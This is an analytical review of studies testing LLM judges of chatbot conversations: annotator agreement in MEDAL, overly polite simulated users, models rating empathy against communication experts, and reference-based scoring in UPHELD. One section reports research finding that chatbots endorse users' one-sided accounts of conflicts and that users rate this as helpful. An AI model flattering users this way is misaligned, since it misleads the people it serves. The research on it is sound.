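The annotators were graduate students and postdocs in linguistics and computational linguistics at the researchers' own institution. Chinese, English, French and Portuguese each had two annotators, at least one of them a native speaker. German and Spanish had one each, so no second person annotated that third of the test set.

Ten annotators each read 100 conversations. For each conversation, they answered eight yes-or-no questions about the chatbot and gave an overall rating, producing 9,000 judgements in total.

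The guidelines included rules on when to mark each defect and when not to. Annotators also had to look up factual claims, treat the exchange as casual online chat, and record anything else that lowered quality under "other".

The researchers rounded the average time that annotators reported up to five hours and paid everyone for that, so annotators spent an average of at most three minutes on each conversation. In that time, they had to read about 270 words, check any doubtful facts and make nine judgements. ABC-Eval's annotators took a median of 15 minutes, although their conversations were about three times as long and they labelled every reply separately. Three minutes is enough to notice an obvious defect, but perhaps not to compare the chatbot's last message with something the user mentioned in the first.

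### How often the annotators agreed

In the four languages with two annotators, the pair gave the same yes-or-no answer 89% of the time on average. For lack of empathy in English, they agreed on 91 of 100 conversations, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48, because two people who rarely flag a defect often agree by chance.

The two figures imply that both annotators found a lack of empathy in only 5 English conversations. Agreement of 91% means that only one annotator flagged the defect in 9 conversations. For alpha to be 0.48, the disagreement expected by chance must be 0.09/0.52, or about 0.17, which corresponds to 19 flags in total. Nine of those come from the conversations where the annotators disagreed, so the other ten come from 5 conversations that both flagged.

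The same calculation works for the other defects and languages. The last two columns of the table give the total results for the 400 conversations that two people labelled.

| Defect | Agreement, by language | Alpha, by language | Both annotators flagged it | Only one flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of empathy | 90–97% | 0.39–0.54 | 14 | 28 |
| Lack of common sense | 91–98% | 0.42–0.66 | 11 | 18 |
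| Irrelevance | 77–92% | 0.26–0.45 | 33 | 70 |
| Incoherence | 68–95% | 0.24–0.59 | 60 | 81 |
| Repetition | 74–97% | 0.28–0.40 | 28 | 68 |
| Falsehood | 94–96% | 0.74–0.84 | 48 | 19 |
| Unsafe content | 93–98% | 0.55–0.82 | 18 | 18 |
| Uninterpretable text | 76–100% | 0.33–1.00 | 20, not counting English | 48 |

Falsehood is the only defect that the annotators usually flagged together, which makes sense because they could look up the answer. Of the conversations that either annotator flagged for missing empathy, both flagged a third. The alphas for that defect average 0.45, about the same as the 0.44 implied by ABC-Eval's figures, even though MEDAL's annotators were linguists and ABC-Eval's came from a labelling company. Professional training doesn't seem to have made empathy much easier to agree on, although MEDAL labelled whole conversations and ABC-Eval labelled single replies.

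The counts for the two hardest defects are very small. Both annotators saw a lack of common sense in only 11 of 400 conversations, including 2 in English. The balanced selection was meant to include many examples of each defect, so the annotators must have rejected many of GPT-4.1's labels, unless GPT-4.1 found too few examples to begin with. Either way, a judge's score on these defects depends on a few dozen conversations, and the annotators disagreed about most of them.

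The percentages also don't show how much flagging varied by language. At least one annotator flagged incoherence in 46 of the Portuguese conversations but only 7 of the French ones. The French pair agreed more often than any other pair, largely because they flagged so little. The researchers selected conversations the same way for both languages, so the French annotators may have been more lenient.

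The annotators also had trouble agreeing on overall ratings. Their scores were within a point of each other for 68% of the Chinese conversations and 84% of the English ones, with alphas of 0.26 and 0.47. After interviewing several annotators, the researchers concluded that differences of personal opinion explained the disagreements. That is plausible for tone and repetition, but less so for incoherence, which often depends on whether the chatbot contradicted something earlier in the conversation. A hurried reader could easily miss such a contradiction.

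### Users who rarely complain

The annotators also found the simulated users convincing, giving nearly all of them a 4 or 5 for sounding human. But rating conversations one at a time can't show that the whole collection contains too many polite, contented people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the usual way of checking simulators and compare whole collections instead.

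Researchers took 1,000 real chatbot conversations, summarized what each user was trying to do, and gave the same tasks to simulated users. The models playing these users included the two families that MEDAL used. When told only to act as a human user, GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 418 words per conversation and Gemma 3 wrote 309, compared with 150 for real users. The simulated users also gave much more praise. About 45% of GPT-4o-mini's feedback labels and about 28% of Gemma 3's would have to change to match the mix of feedback from real users. MEDAL limited its simulated users to one or two sentences, which reduces the wordiness but not necessarily the praise.

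Studies of customer service found similar differences. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and compared them with 31 simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. The customer service agent completed 64% of tasks with people and up to 78% with simulated customers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, counted polite expressions in 39% of simulated customers' messages and 20% of real ones.

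A simulated user who rarely complains gives the judge fewer clues, but real users don't complain often either. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify nearly 239,000 user reactions in real ChatGPT logs. About 14% criticized the chatbot, 1% praised it and the rest did neither.

False reassurance may be the bigger problem. In the keyboard conversation, the user thanks the chatbot for its advice and later reports that things seem to be getting better. There was no keyboard, so the model playing the user made up the improvement. A judge that takes the user's reaction as evidence would conclude that the spatula worked, whereas a real user might have reported a broken key. Similarly, a simulated user who cheerfully thanks the chatbot for a cold reply makes its lack of empathy look acceptable. MEDAL has no version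 of the conversations without the user's reactions, so it can't show how much they influence judges.

Newer simulators have different weaknesses. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, gave five more recent models the beginnings of real conversations in which the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Four of the five disputed or rejected the chatbot's replies more often than the real users had. After a challenge, real users pushed back about 21% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, pushed back slightly less often than real users.

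The simulated users also objected to different things than real users did. GPT-6 Luna mostly reacted to whether the chatbot was right. When a chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken belief, real users pushed back in 12% of cases, but Luna did so in 58%, sometimes correcting the opinion it was supposed to hold. These figures are approximate because another model decided which beliefs were mistaken, but they suggest that rebuilding MEDAL with such a simulator would give judges too many clues about falsehoods. Huang studied only disagreements over what the user believed, so it is unknown whether the simulator would object to a cold reply as a person would.

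### Chatbots that still make visible mistakes

Mendonça and colleagues chose chatbots that supported the six languages, varied in size and could run on the team's own hardware. They say the conversations don't represent the best chatbots available. Even so, the strongest of the eight gave false information in only 2.7% of its conversations, according to GPT-4.1.

Weaker chatbots produce more defects to study, but these may not be the ones that matter most in a current system. Most adults can see that a reply recommending a bread knife is wrong once they stop to think. A stronger chatbot is more likely to give sensible advice that misses what the user needed, and a judge that catches the bread knife mistake may not catch that.

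Other researchers can run the same procedure with newer chatbots, which would also produce conversations that judges haven't seen in training. A defect found in 0.5% of conversations takes ten times as many conversations to collect as one found in 5%, and the labelling model would also have to be good enough to find it. Mendonça and colleagues regard this as an open problem and suggest more refined ways of choosing which conversations people should read.

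## Judging empathy: language models compared with communication experts

When Mendonça and colleagues tested LLM judges against MEDAL's human labels, even the best had an F1+ below 0.4 for detecting a lack of empathy. Kumar and colleagues, however, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, concluded that language models judge empathic communication almost as reliably as experts do. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the models in Kumar and colleagues' study did badly on the question most similar to MEDAL's.

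The study is about the empathy people express in writing, rather than what they feel. A reply counts as empathic if it responds to someone's emotions and situation in a way that could make them feel understood. This definition avoids the question of whether a language model can have empathy.

### Conversations, questions and raters

The researchers drew 50 conversations from each of four collections. In all 200, one person describes a problem and another offers support. The problems range from money worries and awkward social moments to self-harm and discrimination, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). Each collection has its own questions and rating scale.

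| Collection | Conversations | Median length | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers chat about a situation that fits an assigned emotion, such as fear or shame | 75 words | 3 | 5 points |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post about mental health and one reply | 72 words | 3 | 3 points |
| Perceived Empathy | A person's account of a difficult situation and a stranger's written reply | 226 words | 9 | 7 points |
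| Lend an Ear | A participant comforts a language model playing someone with a problem at work | 385 words | 6 | 5 points |

In the Lend an Ear conversations, a language model describes a problem and a person writes the supportive replies, so the raters never judged a chatbot's attempt at empathy.

The three older collections came with crowdworkers' ratings, which the researchers used to choose 10 conversations from the highest-rated quarter, 10 from the lowest and 30 from the middle. They chose the Lend an Ear conversations at random.

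The experts were three of the study's co-authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who trained with one of them. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Kumar and colleagues analysed 3,150 ratings from experts, 3,150 from models and 2,844 from crowdworkers. Most of the crowdworkers' ratings came with the original collections.

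The models had more help than the crowdworkers. Their prompt began with several pages of advice on empathic communication, based on the researchers' reading of the field. In one example, a 52-year-old who just lost their job says they are scared, and the supporter replies that 52 is still young. According to the prompt, such reassurance can gloss over the person's fear. The prompt then included three conversations with the experts' scores, followed by the conversation to be rated. The crowdworkers mostly had just the questions, so a gap between them and the models may partly reflect the instructions.

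### Comparing raters without an answer key

Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) explains that the team measured agreement between raters because there is no objectively right answer to how much empathy a reply contains. If one professor rates a reply 3 for warmth and another rates it 4, both may have good reasons. Treating the first rating as the truth would mark the second professor wrong, along with any model that agreed with her.

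Kumar and colleagues therefore used the experts' agreement with one another on each question as the baseline for the model. Low agreement between experts suggests that the question is vague, so rewriting it may help more than finding a better model. They measured agreement mainly with weighted kappa, and compared the model's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is easier to match than a single expert's ratings.

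### How closely the raters agreed

Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating. The median kappa for crowdworkers was 0.33.

These figures don't show that Gemini outperformed an expert. Suppose each expert's rating is a shared judgement plus that expert's own random error. If any two experts agree at 0.58, a fourth expert of the same quality would agree with the median of the other three at about 0.66. Gemini's 0.60 is slightly below that, which fits the researchers' conclusion that models approach expert reliability.

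The supplement to the study's preprint is less favourable. It compares all three models with the experts, using two kinds of prompt. The medians across the 21 questions work out as follows:

| Model | Prompt with scored examples | Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Gemini's figure with scored examples is 0.53 here but 0.60 in the main results, and the reason for the difference is unclear. All six medians are above the crowdworkers' 0.33, so the finding that models agreed with experts more than crowdworkers did seems secure. The claim of near-expert reliability is weaker for GPT-4o than for the other two models.

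The models also tended to agree more with experts on questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, agreement between experts correlated at 0.67 with agreement between experts and Gemini. The equivalent correlation for crowdworkers was only 0.17. A developer can therefore get some idea of which questions suit a model by first checking whether a few experts agree on the answers, although there are important exceptions.

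Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts, giving higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In one Lend an Ear conversation, a participant says, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something everybody goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

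In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed this way. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give people credit for meaning well, while experts focus on the words. They also acknowledge that the crowdworkers may have put in less effort.

They conclude that training doesn't close the gap, because EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of it and still fell short of the experts on a straightforward question about exploring feelings. But those workers agreed with the experts more than the other crowdworkers did, with an average kappa of 0.53 over their three questions, compared with averages of 0.23 to 0.35 for the other collections. EPITOME's questions and scale were different, so training may not explain the higher agreement, but the figures don't rule it out.

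### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

The table shows ten of the 21 questions. The second column gives the lowest and highest kappa among the three pairs of experts.

| What the rater judges | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's feelings (EPITOME) | 0.74–0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging them to say more (Lend an Ear) | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
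| Giving practical support or advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Giving unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.54–0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Expressing warmth or concern (EPITOME) | 0.35–0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Making the person feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.51–0.62 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing (Lend an Ear) | 0.37–0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.26–0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
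| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour they could point to in the text. A supporter who wants to hear more usually asks a question, and one who gives advice usually suggests something to do. Two raters can then find the same sentence and disagree only about how much it should count.

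Evidence of understanding is less definite. "Being alone is difficult" might show that a supporter understands what a lonely person is going through, or it might be a stock phrase. In one EPITOME conversation, the experts counted that sentence as a weak sign of understanding because it paraphrased the person's situation. A crowdworker saw strong understanding in the same reply, but cited a different sentence, in which the supporter mentioned reconnecting with an old friend. Kumar and colleagues point out that a rater who has to judge a writer's intentions is partly guessing, since a transcript doesn't record intentions.

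This explanation doesn't cover every result. On EPITOME's question about understanding, the second and third experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.62, but the first expert agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The first expert may have read the question differently. The median of three ratings tends to follow two people who agree, so Gemini could score 0.59 by reading the question as the second and third experts did.

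Experts also agreed quite well on whether a reply would make the person feel understood, even though that is hardly visible behaviour. They were probably rating the reply as a whole, so they could agree that it was good without agreeing on which qualities made it good. The Perceived Empathy set has separate questions on whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, but the experts' answers to eight of its nine questions overlapped so much that Kumar and colleagues call many of the questions redundant.

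By contrast, experts agreed less about fluency, with kappa ranging from only 0.11 to 0.41, even though anyone can see whether a reply is easy to read. Nearly all the replies were probably fluent, which would have left the experts few real differences to agree about.

### Relevance and dismissed emotions

Gemini fell well short of the experts on relevance, at 0.23, while crowdworkers did about as well as the experts. In the preprint's supplement, however, Gemini scored 0.45 with scored examples and 0.48 with step-by-step reasoning, both close to the experts' median of 0.49. Claude did about as well, but GPT-4o scored only 0.30 and 0.22. These results are too inconsistent to show that models in general were poor judges of relevance.

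The question is also ambiguous because it asks both whether the replies "seem appropriate to the conversation" and whether they were on topic. A tactless joke about someone's divorce is on topic but inappropriate, so a rater could reasonably score it high or low. The experts' answers to all three Empathetic Dialogues questions overlapped heavily, which suggests that their relevance ratings partly reflected overall quality. The ratings of a model that only checked the topic would therefore differ from theirs.

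The result for dismissing emotions is much more consistent. Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.17 in the main results. In the supplement, every model scored lower still with both prompts, from 0.05 to 0.14. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.35 to 0.51 on the same conversations, so the question was difficult but could be judged with some consistency.

Dismissive replies may have been rare, so kappa would depend on a handful of conversations. This could help explain why the experts agreed less about dismissal than about advice. It explains the gap between Gemini and the experts less well, because both rated the same 50 conversations, though chance disagreements on a few of them could still have widened the gap.

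The models may also have used a broader or narrower definition of dismissal than the experts. Their prompt included a warning that cheerful reassurance can minimize a person's fear, so they may have rated well-meant encouragement as dismissive when the experts did not. Or they may have missed dismissive replies that were polite, such as the one about everybody wishing things were different. A kappa value doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, so researchers would need to know which conversations the models and the experts each rated as dismissive.

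The weak result matters because the same group later used a model to measure dismissal. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised comforting GPT-4o while it played someone in difficulty. Some also received coaching from GPT-4o, and the same model scored everyone's replies for the six Lend an Ear behaviours. The paper reports that coaching reduced dismissive replies by 0.43 standard deviations. It cites the earlier study as evidence that models can rate these behaviours reliably, but in that study GPT-4o's kappa with experts for dismissing emotions was 0.11 at best. Coaching may well have helped, but it is doubtful that GPT-4o was measuring what the experts meant by dismissal.

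### How the results fit with MEDAL's

MEDAL's definition of a lack of empathy includes dismissive replies, so the closest match among the 21 questions in the Kumar study is the one about dismissing emotions.

The two studies' scores can be roughly compared by converting MEDAL's to kappa. In the four MEDAL languages with two annotators, each annotator flagged a lack of empathy in an average of 28 out of 400 conversations. A judge that flagged the same number and had an F1+ of 0.4 would have a kappa of about 0.35. MEDAL's best judges were below that, while agreement between the annotators corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. In the Kumar study, Gemini reached 0.17 on dismissal, and the median between experts was 0.49. On the most comparable question, the models in both studies agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

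Most of Gemini's good results came from a different task, grading behaviour that is often present to some degree. A judge can score well at grading and still miss the worst cases. Suppose people rate the warmth of 100 replies from 1 to 5, giving 5 replies a 1, 20 a 2, 30 a 3, 30 a 4 and 15 a 5. A judge gives the same ratings, except that it gives the five coldest replies a 3. Its weighted kappa is 0.91. But if a rating of 1 counts as lacking empathy, the judge has found none of the five defects, and its F1+ is 0.

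The studies differ in several other ways that could have affected the results:

- Kumar's raters were communication experts, whereas MEDAL's were linguists who spent only a few minutes on each conversation.
- Kumar's conversations were all in English and contained replies by people to someone in difficulty. MEDAL's were in six languages and contained chatbots' replies, often in casual conversation.
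- Kumar's models received advice on empathy and scored examples. MEDAL's judges received the annotators' guidelines and had to look for eight defects at once.
- No model took part in both tests.

The Kumar results rule out some of these differences as explanations for the low score on dismissal. The same experts and the same version of Gemini answered all six Lend an Ear questions about the same 50 conversations. Gemini's kappa was between 0.59 and 0.86 on five of the questions but 0.17 on the one about dismissal. The drop must therefore come from something specific to that question, such as how rare or subtle dismissal was, or how Gemini interpreted it.

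We can't isolate the causes of differences between the two studies in the same way, because they used different raters, conversations, prompts and models. Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on the MEDAL conversations would remove one difference. Having Kumar's experts label those conversations would remove another and show whether MEDAL's annotators had missed coldness or marked it where there was none.

A newer study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), narrows one of the gaps by testing models on a chatbot's replies. GPT-5.6 Luna responded to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rated how much each reply soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 of the replies.

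| Behaviour | Between the two experts | Qwen3.8-Max and experts' average | Claude Sonnet 5 and experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Offering another view | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

These weighted kappas are similar to those in the Kumar study, so models' ability to grade empathy probably isn't limited to people's writing. The scores for endorsement are higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but Chi and colleagues warn against treating them as better because averaging two ratings removes some individual error. The experts' figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

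Like most of the Kumar results, these figures measure the grading of how strongly a behaviour appears. Soothing occurred to some degree in most of the replies, and the researchers chose replies to include both high and low levels of endorsement. Chi and colleagues had raters first mark whether each behaviour was present and then grade its strength, partly because weighted kappa becomes unstable for rare behaviours. A similar first step in the Kumar study would have made the result for dismissal easier to interpret.

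### Whose judgement should count

The comparisons so far use the experts' ratings as the standard. The Perceived Empathy collection also includes ratings from the people who asked for support, on six of its nine questions. Crowdworkers agreed with these people more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11 for the experts.

These six questions are all about how the reply would make the person feel, which the person can report directly but an expert has to predict. If the person felt understood, it is hard to see how an expert reading the exchange could overrule them. On these questions, a model that closely imitates experts may also be learning their mistakes about how people feel.

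Kumar and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation. The people who received support mostly gave ratings of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness to someone who had tried to help. Crowdworkers also rated generously, so the two groups could have agreed just because both used the top of the scale. The experts' stricter ratings would lower their weighted kappa with the recipients even if both groups ranked the replies in the same order. Comparing the rankings would help show whether the experts misjudged the replies or only used the scale differently.

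An older dataset shows that the gap isn't limited to this group of experts. In *Empathic Conversations* (2022), participants rated how empathetic their partner seemed, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with the empathy labels given to individual turns. Researchers often call both measures "empathy", though the correlation may be low partly because the ratings describe a whole conversation and the labels describe single turns.

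Untrained people do agree with models when the difference between two conversations is large enough. In the follow-up study, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. GPT-4o had already given each conversation an overall score. When the scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 73% at five points and 93% at ten. The ranking based on people's choices had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with GPT-4o's scores.

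That is good evidence that the scores reflect something ordinary readers value. It is less useful for judging a fluent chatbot whose replies are all fairly kind, because the researchers chose conversations from across the full range of quality. The readers were also imagining how someone else would feel, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4o could predict how the person receiving support would react.

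The person receiving support may also be badly placed to notice some things. In the study by Chi and colleagues, 94 untrained adults looked for the same behaviours as the clinically trained annotators. By majority vote, they found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. They also rated GPT-5.6 Luna about equally helpful whether it was told to act as a friend, a therapist or neither, even though the friend version endorsed users' interpretations more and offered fewer alternatives. Someone who has just had an argument may enjoy hearing that the other person was entirely to blame, but that doesn't make it good support.

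Endorsement can be appropriate, since some users really have been treated unfairly. The raters were also reading replies to other people's posts, so they may not have reacted as the original posters would. Even so, a developer can't learn from a high helpfulness rating how often a chatbot reinforces a one-sided account. Matthew Groh, a co-author of the Kumar study, told Northwestern University that chatbots still need to learn from experts when to confront users.

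A user's impression of a chatbot may also differ from its effect on their behaviour. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave 13 people three versions of an exercise coach based on GPT-4o over six weeks. One version was instructed to avoid empathy, one kept the model's usual manner, and one responded to signs of distress in a way modelled on health professionals. Participants struggled to tell them apart and often rated the unempathetic coach as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathetic versions were associated with larger average increases in daily steps. The sample is too small to prove that empathy made people walk more, but the result is a reason to measure outcomes separately from users' impressions.

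Researchers still debate whether participants themselves or outside annotators should label empathy data, according to the systematic review *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023). The review found 13 datasets labelled by participants and 30 labelled by outside annotators.

The standard for testing a judge should depend on what the judge is meant to measure. The person in the conversation is the best authority on whether a reply made them feel heard. Trained readers can better tell whether it gave unsolicited advice or endorsed a doubtful accusation. For an exercise coach, the user's step count may matter more than either opinion. MEDAL and most of the Kumar study measure how closely a judge agrees with outside readers, so a high score in either would not show that the judge can detect how users felt.

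## UPHELD: testing judges when human annotators disagree

UPHELD's annotators compared each chatbot reply with one that a professional writer had composed for the same point in the conversation, whereas annotators in most of the tests so far assessed the reply on its own. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen built this dataset at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and used it to test LLM judges alongside older measures of text similarity (*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, 2026). They had five people rate each reply, so they could also check how a judge's score changes with the level of human agreement.

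### Comparing a model's turn with a writer's

Freelance writers composed 800 conversations between a user and an assistant, averaging about 11 turns. The users want help with everyday matters such as choosing a university course, cancelling a subscription or solving a maths problem. The researchers cut the conversations off at each turn and had nine models write the next one. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, and included a version of Llama 3.1 70B the team had fine-tuned on other UPHELD conversations. As controls, the researchers added GPT-4o's paraphrase of the writer's turn and a random reply.

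Annotators saw the conversation so far, the writer's turn and the proposed turn, without being told where either came from. They gave three ratings:

- **Content:** how far the two turns convey the same information, from 1 to 5.
- **Style:** whether the two turns sound like the same person, with a choice of 1, 3 or 5.
- **Reasonableness:** whether the proposed turn is a reasonable way to continue, yes or no.

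In one conversation, the user asks how much money Janet has if she starts with five dollars, spends three and gets a dollar fifty back. The writer's assistant says three dollars and fifty cents and offers to explain. The model works through the sum step by step and reaches $3.50. An annotator called the model's turn reasonable but gave it a 2 for content and a 1 for style.

### Automatic measures of similarity

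The writer's turn serves as a reference, a model answer against which to score other answers. The simplest measures count shared words. ROUGE-1, for example, is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{\text{words of the reference that also appear in the proposed turn}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

The writer's first sentence about Janet has seven words, and the model's turn contains only two of them, "Janet" and "has". ROUGE-1 for that sentence is therefore 0.29, although both turns give the same answer.

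Embedding similarity is less sensitive to wording. An embedding model converts each turn into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, **u** and **v**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

A third type of measure, BERTScore, matches individual words by their meaning in context.

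The LLM judge also received both turns, along with the conversation. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 1 to 5, with or without an explanation. Subasic and colleagues don't name the judge model, so the results can't be tied to any model or date. GPT-4o appears elsewhere in their work, but nothing links it to these scores.

The researchers also trained three statistical models to predict the human ratings from all the automatic scores. Linear regression multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A support vector machine (SVM) can fit more complicated relationships, and a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows how the scores correlated with human ratings.

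| Measure | UPHELD, content | UPHELD, style | LLM Arena, content | Topical-Chat, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 with explanation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
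| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Linear regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The last two columns come from older collections that the researchers used to check their results. LLM Arena contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the researchers used the reply that humans preferred as the reference. Topical-Chat contains conversations between people on set topics. GPT-4o wrote an alternative reply for each reference, and annotators rated it under the UPHELD instructions.

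### Why the judges' scores are hard to interpret

Embedding similarity beat every version of the LLM judge on UPHELD's content ratings. Subasic and colleagues conclude that LLM judges evaluate longer conversations poorly, but the prompts in their appendix make that conclusion doubtful.

The lowest score, 0.23, came from a prompt for judging whether the "continuation" seemed natural and written by a person, while the annotators were rating whether two turns conveyed the same information. The prompt also labeled the writer's turn "continuation", so a judge that followed it literally would have assessed the wrong text. These two problems explain the drop from 0.40 better than the request for an explanation does.

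None of the four prompts mentions style, so the style column shows only how well judgements about information or naturalness predict style ratings. The paper's abstract describes the judges as working without a reference, but every prompt includes the writer's turn. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a judge can evaluate a conversation without a reference.

The researchers also gave the judge the annotators' own instructions, which removes the mismatch. The correlation for content was then 0.36, compared with 0.40 for their best prompt. This is better evidence that the unnamed judge was mediocre at the task, but it covers only one model.

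Embedding similarity also had some advantages. It produces a finely graded score, while a yes-or-no judge has only two values to match against a five-point scale. If the researchers included the random replies and paraphrases in the correlations, those may also have helped it, because a similarity measure can easily tell a paraphrase from an unrelated sentence.

### The claimed gain from combining measures

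Subasic and colleagues report that the random forest improved on the best single measure by 30% to 40%, but in their results the correlation rose by 9% for content (from 0.58 to 0.63) and 49% for style (from 0.41 to 0.61). The average of these two gains is 29%, which may be the source of the "approximately 30%" in the abstract. Elsewhere, they describe the 30% as a gain over individual LLM judges, but the gain over the best judge was 58% for content and 74% for style.

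The random forest did much worse on the other collections. Its correlation for content fell to 0.23 on LLM Arena and 0.32 on Topical-Chat, below those of most of the measures it combined. For style, it fell to 0.04 and 0.22. It had apparently learned patterns specific to UPHELD.

Part of the forest's success on UPHELD may also come from how the researchers divided the data. They tested on a fifth of it at a time, but don't say whether all five ratings of a reply stayed in the same part. If they didn't, the forest could have trained on one annotator's rating of a reply and been tested on another's rating of the same reply. This could explain why its correlation for reasonableness reached 0.52 on UPHELD, where no single measure exceeded 0.17, but only 0.18 and 0.04 on the other collections.

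The SVM was more dependable. It beat every individual measure for style on all three collections, but for content it never beat the best one, and on UPHELD it scored 0.55, below embedding similarity alone. A developer with a new collection doesn't know in advance which individual measure will do best, so the SVM's consistency could be useful.

### Similarity to one reply is not quality

A model can write a good reply that differs from the writer's. One of UPHELD's users has just learned that their fiancé cheated, and asks how anything can have meaning now. The writer's assistant answers, "Life is meaningless! I'm sorry you're so upset," and asks whether the couple might make amends. The model wrote that it's normal to question life's meaning when such an important relationship ends. An annotator gave the model's reply a 3 for both content and style. Most people would probably find it kinder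 than the writer's, but a reply more similar to the writer's would have scored higher.

The instructions make the similarity scores an even weaker measure of quality. A turn that contained everything in the reference plus further relevant detail could get at most a 3 for content. Annotators also had to give an unreadable turn a 3, so it could score higher than a sensible reply that took the conversation in another direction.

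The penalty for extra detail may help explain why GPT-3.5 received higher ratings than the newer GPT-4o. When the researchers looked at 60 turns where the two models' scores differed, they found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. Their fine-tuned Llama model scored about 40% higher than the older models for content and style, but reasonableness hardly varied between models. Training on the writers' conversations evidently made the model write more like them, which doesn't necessarily mean its replies were better.

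Subasic and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that style and reasonableness can be rated even when many replies are possible, and that most UPHELD conversations are about tasks with a fairly definite answer. For example, people are less likely to disagree about how to make a Caesar salad than about who makes the best one.

They tested the second argument with GPT-4o. It wrote 100 open-ended questions and answered each one twice, with a setting that allows some random variation. It also wrote two replies at each of 100 points in UPHELD conversations. GPT-4o then judged that the two responses had similar content in 93% of the UPHELD pairs and 74% of the open-ended pairs.

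A 19-point difference is too large to be chance with samples of this size, so UPHELD's conversations probably leave less room for variation. But both replies came from the same model, which may repeat itself even when other good replies exist. The 74% figure suggests that it does, since those questions were supposed to have many possible answers. GPT-4o also judged the similarity, although the main experiment had found an LLM judge unreliable at almost the same task.

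The paper's annotated examples suggest the opposite. Of the 12 proposed turns that an annotator called reasonable, 7 got a 1 or 2 for content. The researchers selected these examples and a single annotator rated each, so the proportion may not hold for the whole dataset. But the examples do show that a reasonable reply can score badly for similarity. The conversations also include debates and life advice, and one user asks whether humanity is good or evil.

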